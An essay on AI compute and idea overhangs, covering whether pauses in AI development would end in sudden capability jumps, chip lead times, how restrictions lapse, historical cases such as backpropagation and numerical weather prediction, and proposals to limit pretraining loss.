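Developers also learn by building models, which makes a full catch-up less likely. AI Impacts gives the example that a company would do better at a training run of 10^28 FLOP if it had completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Each generation of models brings in money, staff and data for the next. After a long pause, a company might have the chips and the published papers but lack the experience of building the generations it skipped.

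### A search through several hundred graphs

If pauses usually led to jumps, there should be examples in other technologies. Heninger looked for them in the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly record a technology's cost and output over time, and in 21 case studies from research on discontinuities. Together, the two collections contained several hundred graphs.

Heninger looked for graphs that showed a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The next step was to find out whether an outside event such as a war or a law had caused the pause, and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. Heninger also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

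The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when industry turned to war production, and made no significant progress until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years and stalled again just short of the line projected from the 1920s and 1930s. Heninger adds that land speed records have little economic or military value. If they had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

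The graph for fibre-optic cables fits the pattern better, but nothing outside the technology caused the pause. Engineers needed three new developments at once to get from the third generation of cables to the fourth. That step took longer than earlier ones and brought a bigger gain.

The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods kept improving. Heninger could not find comparable cost data from before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. People expect little overhang in other fields, such as nuclear power. Advocates of nuclear power say that lighter regulation could make reactors ten times cheaper to build. If the trend of the 1960s had continued unseen, lifting the rules would make reactors a million times cheaper.

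Heninger concludes that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than leap ahead. A search of several hundred graphs found no good example of such a leap, but most of those technologies were never stopped while their main input kept improving, so they don't test the conclusion. Of the cases Heninger describes, only the land speed record clearly was, though alcohol may have been too. Progress on the land speed record did speed up, and the alcohol data are too poor to judge. The search shows that such jumps are rare, but not how often they would follow a pause in which chips kept improving.

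### Who would buy the chips

Chips might improve more slowly during a pause in AI, because chipmakers would have less reason to invest. Record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, as Heninger points out, whereas AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Investors might also lose interest in AI companies, and students might choose other careers.

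The essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* applies this to everything AI progress needs, including algorithms and the software that runs large training jobs. Some of this work has to happen in order, so steps skipped during a pause could take nearly as long afterward as they would have taken without the pause.

Several readers replied that people would still buy chips to play video games and to run existing AI models, even if nobody could train larger ones. The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A ban on all AI development might well shrink the chip industry. A cap on training alone would let companies keep selling access to their current models. Plan A calls for more data centres, so that developers have spare compute for safer but less efficient designs, such as models whose written reasoning people can read.

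One reader estimated that the first large training run after a three-year pause would be effectively about 32,000 times larger than those before the pause. The estimate assumes three new generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, which would give 64 times as much compute for the same money. It also assumes an equal gain from algorithms and a doubling of spending every year. The result is too high to be plausible, because it requires hardware alone to improve fourfold a year. Training compute has grown about that fast, but rising budgets contributed to that growth. At the growth rates in the example above, three years without a pause would bring only a 1,728-fold gain.

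*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* distinguishes overhangs in investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and argues that reducing one means increasing the others. It concludes that if powerful AI is near, a pause in software improvements could make the eventual takeoff much faster, partly because developers could run more AI researchers at the start. This conclusion assumes that investment and hardware keep growing, which Heninger doubts.

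Even with plenty of money, developers need time to obtain hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how the wait grows with the size of the investment:

| Step | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
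| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Every tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year. Investors also prefer to expand in steps, so they can see whether the last step paid off.

A jump on the first day therefore requires chips that are already installed. A limit on the size of training runs leaves many such chips in place. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024. Such a company could immediately train a much larger model by moving chips from experiments, and an even larger one by also taking chips that serve customers. If export controls were lifted, buyers would have to wait for chips to arrive from abroad and perhaps for new buildings. A limit on how many chips anyone may own would leave even fewer chips to release.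 The doubling of usable hardware in the example best fits a limit on the size of training runs.

### How restrictions end

A jump requires the restriction to end suddenly, and governments rarely lift rules suddenly. Heninger argues that governments find it easier to pass a regulation than to repeal it. The people who won a temporary ban are still around when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has less money than before. Bans also tend to be followed by stricter rules than existed before them. The Asilomar guidelines on recombinant DNA, for example, replaced a temporary ban on all such experiments, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the ban.

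The record of US chip controls is less reassuring. In 2025 the government reversed both its halt on sales of Nvidia's H20 chips and its caps on chip sales to most countries within four months of issuing them, although it kept the main ban on the best chips.

AI Impacts lists several ways a limit on training compute could suddenly disappear. The law might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government frightened by a rival country's success might repeal it. Evasion has the same effect for a company that can secretly train a larger model.

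An agreement between rivals can also collapse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a supplement to Plan A that gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years.

Hardware growth during a pause may make the agreement more likely to collapse. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other, with compute doubling every six months. If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years, it would have 16 times as much compute and need only 5.7 months, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond. Deterring cheating would therefore take more and more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring becomes too expensive for the agreement to last beyond about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring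 extends this to 32 months, which is still shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A's scenario.

These figures come from assumed values, not measurements, and joint safety research could also extend the agreement. But in the model, accumulating hardware increases both the possible jump and the temptation to start it, two premises that people usually discuss separately.

### Whether a late burst is worse than steady progress

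A pause could be worthwhile even if it ended in a jump in capabilities. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that the case against pausing gives more weight to a side effect of the pause than to its main effect, delay. The usual justification is that safety researchers learn most while models are close to the dangerous level, so a pause that shortens this stage would take away their most valuable time. But many who argue this also expect the stage to last only a year or two without a pause. A pause would shorten it only if developers caught up within months, which the essay considers unlikely. One reader replied that a realistic pause would stop only the largest training runs, while hardware and algorithms would keep improving almost as fast as before.

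Faster progress is also not necessarily more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that would take 18 months to get from automating AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. By Gan's equations, if the laboratory pauses for a year at the start while its compute keeps growing, it then makes the same progress in about 11 months, so the pause delays the end by only about five months.

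In this model, some of the risk accumulates for as long as a powerful AI system is in use, and the rest comes from each increase in capability, regardless of its speed. The faster climb after the early pause leaves less time at the dangerous levels, so the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points from a baseline of 75%, even if safety researchers learn nothing during it. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance because the laboratory spends the extra year with a more dangerous system.

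The result depends on the assumption that a step is no more dangerous when developers take it quickly. People who fear an overhang think faster steps are more dangerous, because there would be less time to test each model and respond to what it could do. Gan accepts that if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up could add risk. Nobody has measured how danger changes with speed, which matters more to the argument than the size of the jump.

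The starting level of risk also matters. Forethought reasons that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it 100 times faster can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, a pause that builds up compute could create the risk of one.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 50% chance of a great future after a ten-year slowdown that relies on crude compute caps, compared with 20% without any slowdown and 95% if governments carry out Plan A well. These are one person's guesses, but that person takes stored-up compute seriously and still prefers a crude slowdown to none.

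### Lifting a limit gradually

If the danger comes from lifting a limit suddenly, governments could lift it slowly. AI Impacts favours a gradually rising ceiling, or safety checks on large training runs, over a ceiling that simply expires.

Suppose that in the hypothetical example, the ceiling on T rises fourfold a year after the first three years instead of disappearing. If usable hardware continues to double every year, the ceiling catches up with it after another three years and no longer limits anyone. With scale-neutral algorithms, capability grows 12-fold a year during those three years, as it did before the cap. With scale-dependent algorithms, it grows 16-fold a year, which is faster than before but much less abrupt than a 64-fold jump in a day. A gradual end also preserves more of the delay. In the scale-neutral case, developers are 20 months behind the uncapped trend at the end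 of the six years, whereas they would have been only ten months behind on the first day after a sudden end.

A schedule doesn't help if the agreement collapses or somebody evades it, so Plan A tries to remove the stored compute if the deal fails. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. If either side returned to racing, both would lose these centres and fall back on smaller stocks of chips agreed in advance. Forethought doubts that governments would go through with this. To punish an American violation, China would have to give up its own data centres and the factories and robots that could rebuild them, which by then could make up most of its economy.

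Forethought leans towards starting instead with a ban on new chip factories and data centres while software improves slowly. That would leave far less hardware for anyone to exploit if the deal broke down. Governments could add compute later, whereas a country that had built huge data centres would be very reluctant to destroy them. Epoch AI's lead times support this part of the case, since a country that broke the ban would need four or five years to build an advanced chip factory, unless AI and robots had made construction much faster.

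Software is easier to steal than chips, so secret projects would benefit from whatever the official ones discovered. Forethought suggests that official projects should strongly favour scale-dependent algorithms, because a group with few chips could not make much use of them. But these algorithms also make the end of a training cap more abrupt, so favouring them is a safeguard only as long as the limits on hardware hold.

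## What the cases share, and what they imply for forecasting sudden jumps

Four AI methods are well known for having waited for computing power. The waits varied widely in length, and not all of them ended in a sudden jump.

| Method | Years waited | What was missing besides compute | How sudden the arrival was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 24 (1986–2010) | Good starting weights, better activation functions, varied training images, interest in deep networks | A record by four images on an almost solved test |
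| Convolutional networks | 23 (1989–2012) | A million labelled photographs, dropout | Three to six years of progress at once, judged against a very short earlier record |
| Attention | 3 (2014–2017), or 26 from its 1991 relative | Residual connections, layer normalization, willingness to drop recurrent networks | Unclear, because the earlier record covers only a few months |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 32 (1992–2024) | Base models that already solved some hard problems, questions with checkable answers | About nine months of progress at once, then more than twice the old pace |

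### Affordable machines and the last missing parts

Compute was never the only thing missing, but the other parts followed fairly soon once researchers had fast enough machines. The backpropagation record came three years after Nvidia released CUDA, and AlexNet came two years after that. By 2013 a single graphics card could have trained the base Transformer in ten days, four years before anyone designed it. Reasoning models came 18 months after GPT-4. In all four cases, success came between one and a half and five years after adequate hardware was available, however long the idea had been in print.

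If the same lag followed the end of a compute limit, much of the catch-up would take years. This is a rough guide at best, because people judge in hindsight when hardware became adequate, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research that used to fill those years. A laboratory that had prepared during the limit would also start with more of the necessary components ready.

Algorithms that waited longer for computing power did not produce bigger jumps. Reinforcement learning waited longest, yet its first gain on a broad index of abilities was small. Its progress looked sudden mostly on narrow tests that suited the method, such as competition mathematics, while Epoch AI found no acceleration on one programming test.

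The arrival also came at different times for different companies. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous author notes that the 2024 break in the index came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's best scores began to rise about twice as fast that year, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both breaks and reached Anthropic later. If so, each company sped up once, and a forecaster who multiplied the two breaks together would wrongly expect progress at four times the original pace.

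Forecasters could not have reliably predicted these successes by counting the methods that needed more computing power than was available to run properly. In 1995, a list of every such published method would have included backpropagation and convolutional networks but not Williams's learning rule. That rule already ran well on small problems, and there was no sign that it would one day be used to train language models to reason.

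### Weather forecasts by hand and by ENIAC

Weather forecasting is a similar case from outside AI. In *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922), the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed dividing the atmosphere into boxes and recording the pressure, wind, temperature and moisture in each. The laws of physics give how fast each quantity is changing. The forecaster uses these rates to calculate the values a few hours later, then repeats the calculation from the new values.

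Richardson tried to calculate the weather for 20 May 1910 by hand. Working out the change over six hours in two columns of air took him about six weeks. He calculated that the pressure rose by 145 hectopascals at a place in Germany where it had barely changed. The pressure difference between a severe storm and a strong high is usually only about 100 hectopascals. He estimated that 64,000 people calculating together could just keep pace with the world's weather.

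A faster computer would have given Richardson the same wrong answer sooner. Peter Lynch, an Irish meteorologist, confirmed this in *The Emergence of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2006) by programming Richardson's method and getting almost exactly his result. The error came from the starting data, where small errors in the measured winds implied that a huge amount of air was flowing into the column. When Lynch smoothed the data with a mathematical filter, the predicted pressure change fell to less than 1 hectopascal.

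Richardson's method had another flaw that would not show up in a single step. In 1928 Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy showed that errors can grow without limit if a wave crosses more than one box in one time step. Richardson's boxes were about 200 kilometres wide, and the fastest waves in his equations, at about 300 metres a second, cross that distance in about 11 minutes. Steps of several hours would therefore have ruined any longer forecast. In 1948 the American meteorologist Jule Charney removed the problem by simplifying the equations to leave out the fast waves.

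Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann ran a version of the simplified equations in 1950 on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Their model had a single layer of air and 270 grid points. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, but the forecasts resembled the actual weather. Weather balloons with radio transmitters, which had become more common since the 1930s, supplied measurements from high in the atmosphere that Richardson had mostly lacked.

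The wait for a working computer forecast was therefore 28 years, during which forecasters lacked theory and data as well as computing speed. Sweden began regular computer forecasts in 1954 and the United States in 1955. American forecasters returned to equations close to Richardson's in 1966, once their machines were fast enough to take short time steps. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, estimate that forecasts have since gained about one day of useful range per decade.

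Weather forecasts improved slowly compared with the growth in computing power. In 2008 Lynch and a colleague repeated the ENIAC forecasts on a Nokia phone, which took less than a second for each day of weather, more than 80,000 times as fast as ENIAC. Forecasts improved gradually because small errors in the starting data double every couple of days, so even a large gain in accuracy extends their range only a little. Language models behave somewhat similarly, since each further cut in their loss takes many times more compute. A method long held back by a lack of computing power can therefore still improve slowly once that power is available.

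### Ideas that never woke up

All of these ideas eventually succeeded, so they make it seem more likely than it is that a failing method only needs more compute. Suppose that by 1990 researchers had published 1,000 methods that did nothing useful on the computers of the day, and that faster machines later made ten of them useful. Someone who studied only those ten would conclude that a disappointing method probably needs a bigger computer, even though a bigger computer would help only 1% of the methods. Nobody has made the real count, because people rarely write histories of methods that stayed useless.

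Faster machines and more labelled data also made some ideas largely unnecessary, among them layer-by-layer pre-training and hand-designed image features.

Even the ideas that succeeded may owe their success partly to the kind of computer available at the time. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this "the hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. An idea wins the lottery if it suits the hardware and software of its time, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks won because graphics chips happened to suit them. Hooker's example of a possible loser is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. Some of its operations run poorly on chips built for large matrix multiplications.

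Chipmakers now design their products around the methods that have succeeded, so other methods may fall further behind even as total compute grows. This makes the size of an idea overhang hard to define, and a forecaster can't judge it from FLOP alone. A thousand times more of today's chips would help ideas that resemble today's networks, but might do little for an idea that needs a different kind of machine.

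### How often technologies jump

One way around the selection problem is to start with technologies instead of famous ideas. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts examined 37 trends, such as the size of ships and the temperature at which materials become superconducting. Ten events clearly advanced one of these measures in a single step by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. One was the arrival of the first nuclear weapons, which released vastly more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

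Turning this into a yearly rate requires assuming how long the trends ran. If they averaged 100 years each, ten events in 3,700 years would be one every 370 years, which is a chance of about 0.27% a year for any one measure, or just under 3% over a decade. The true figure for an ordinary technology is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after somebody suggested they contained a jump.

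AI has hundreds of tests, though, so the chance that at least one of them jumps is much higher. With 100 independent tests, each with the same 0.27% chance, it would be about 24% a year. Scores on related tests tend to rise together, so the real figure would differ, but a large jump on one benchmark is weak evidence of a jump in AI as a whole. None of the four AI methods came close to a century's progress on a broad measure.

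Heninger found hardly any pauses that ended in a sudden jump, and observes that discontinuities more often follow accelerating growth than a pause. This pattern suggests that a field that is already speeding up deserves more attention than one that has stalled, although a field held back by a compute limit could be an exception.

### How many ideas are waiting now

The MIT group's experiments give an estimate of the past stock of waiting ideas by comparing how much the same innovations helped at small and large scales. No equivalent estimate exists for ideas waiting today, because measuring how much a method helps at a much larger scale requires compute that is not yet available.

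Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, tried to get at the question by imagination in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He asked what people could have built with the ideas of 2020 if their computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster. He described five projects:

- a much larger language model, refined with feedback and organised into teams of copies
- a game-playing system trained on an enormous range of games
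- a simulation of evolution
- engineering design by brute-force physical simulation
- a detailed imitation of a human brain

Developers pursued something like the language-model project, and it needed far less compute than the exercise allowed. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, so a trillion times as much would be 3 × 10^35 FLOP. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each. 10^26 FLOP is about 320 times GPT-3's training compute, an increase of 2.5 orders of magnitude out of the twelve the exercise allowed.

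The exercise correctly identified an idea that would work better with more compute, but it could not show how much compute was enough. As developers scaled up the methods of 2020, they also added better data, better designs and reinforcement learning for reasoning. A list of ideas now waiting for compute would have the same weakness, because it would leave out whatever people discover while scaling them up.

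Some of the gains since then did not need bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A team in 2019 that knew the later methods could have matched GPT-2 with a tiny fraction of the hardware it already had. This was a hardware overhang, and counting the ideas in print in 2019 would not have revealed most of those methods.

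AI agents offer a newer way to explore the stock of ideas, since they can try published ones much faster than people can. METR found in 2026 that agents use up the easy improvements quickly. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which people and AI agents try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. By April 2026, agents had contributed four of the contest's recent improvements.

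Even so, many ideas may be left. The speedrun's third record introduced Muon, an important new training rule, but another substantial idea, paired head attention, appeared only at the 58th. Agents may also have seen the best tricks in their training data, and nobody records the attempts that failed. Above all, the contest uses a model with about 124 million weights, so ideas that help only at a much larger scale would not show up in it.

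### The faster fall in pretraining loss since early 2026

Some models may already have incorporated a stock of unused ideas all at once. That would help explain why, as Cotra and Denain found, OpenAI's pretraining loss on its own code began falling seven times as fast.

The company reports this loss as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures, which convert into typical probabilities as follows.

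| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences look small, but they multiply over a long text. Lowering the log-perplexity by 0.15 makes a typical 100-token passage about three million (e^15) times more probable.

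OpenAI's progress in pretraining had almost stopped before the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite being almost three years apart, and that the loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Most of the company's gains in between came from reasoning models and other training after pretraining.

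By November 2026, the faster pace had lasted about nine months. At seven times the old pace, that equals a little over five years of earlier progress. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. At those rates, the gain would be three to seven and a half years. The gain is below the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, and it came through several models instead of in one step.

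#### Stored research, AI researchers or the measurement

The cause is still uncertain. gw suspects that OpenAI applied two years of stored research to compute it had not been using, and calls this "the null hypothesis to beat". The explanation fits the timing. The models at the start and end of the acceleration came out five or six months apart, and outsiders think a very large training run takes three or four months, which would have left time to fix the problems with pretraining and then scale up.

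A rough calculation suggests that two years of stored progress would have been enough to lower the loss on OpenAI's code from 0.91 to 0.76. In the MIT experiments, ten times as much compute cut a Transformer's excess loss (the loss above its floor) by 19%. At the same rate, the drop on OpenAI's code would take about seven times the effective compute if the floor is zero, or 45 times if it is 0.4. If effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, that is 10 to 18 months of ordinary progress. But the 19% figure comes from tiny models trained on other text, so the rate could be quite different for OpenAI's code.

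Anthropic's record fits the same explanation. Techkoll reports that the loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but with a less obvious break, partly because it had kept falling in the years when the loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat. A company with no lull would have had less unused research to apply. However, the two companies test their models on different texts, so their loss curves aren't directly comparable.

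AI systems may also have made research faster. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share drops below half after allowing for growth in the compute available for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, though it has been increasing.

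These explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was using up stored research, the fall in loss should slow once its models have caught up with what its researchers know. If AI is doing more and more of the research, loss could keep falling as fast or faster. Pachocki's post describes an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as possible as soon as 2027, which would be hard to explain with stored research alone.

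Part of the break might come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. An uncorrected change would hide some of the progress after GPT-4 and make the later fall look more abrupt, though it would not produce the fall by itself. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has also worried that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

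The test text is also all code, so a larger share of code in the training data would lower the loss on this sample more than it improved the model in general. Raschka gives choosing that share as an example of the routine work that still improves pretraining. Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more than better designs in the years up to 2025, so a change in data would not be surprising. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods, but OpenAI has not published that chart.

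#### A break in loss without a break in abilities

General measures of ability show no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers, who suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Getting better at this can raise test scores while the base model's loss hardly changes.

OpenAI's earlier models fit this suggestion. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss. Yet they scored 127 and 149, respectively, on the capability index. A forecaster would have had to watch both measures to catch the arrival of reasoning models, which didn't show up in the loss, and the 2026 change in pretraining, which didn't show up in the index.

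### What a limit on loss would store

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures partly to support a new kind of limit, under which developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor what their models do. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but expect it to create a significant overhang. Companies would keep discovering better training methods without fully using them, and thieves could pass those methods to a company or country outside the agreement.

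Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI stores something:

| Limit | What builds up |
|---|---|
| Lowest permitted pretraining loss | Better algorithms that companies have found but not used |
| Share of compute for capabilities research | Chips that companies could move back to research |
| Delay before companies may use new models | More capable models waiting for use |

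A limit on loss would build up a somewhat smaller overhang than a limit on all capabilities, because companies could still improve their models after pretraining. This is also its main weakness, since Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could already turn an existing base model into an AI researcher better than any human. There is a precedent in reasoning models, which became much more capable even though the loss of their base models had barely changed. Lorica reports that Anthropic similarly worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

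Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately crude example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model would appear infinitely bad at predicting text. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well. A loss limit would at least make part of the stock measurable. As companies found better methods, they would need less compute to reach the permitted loss, and auditors could track the decrease. If the compute needed fell from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the companies would have stored at least a tenfold gain. This estimate would understate the gain from methods that work better at larger scale.
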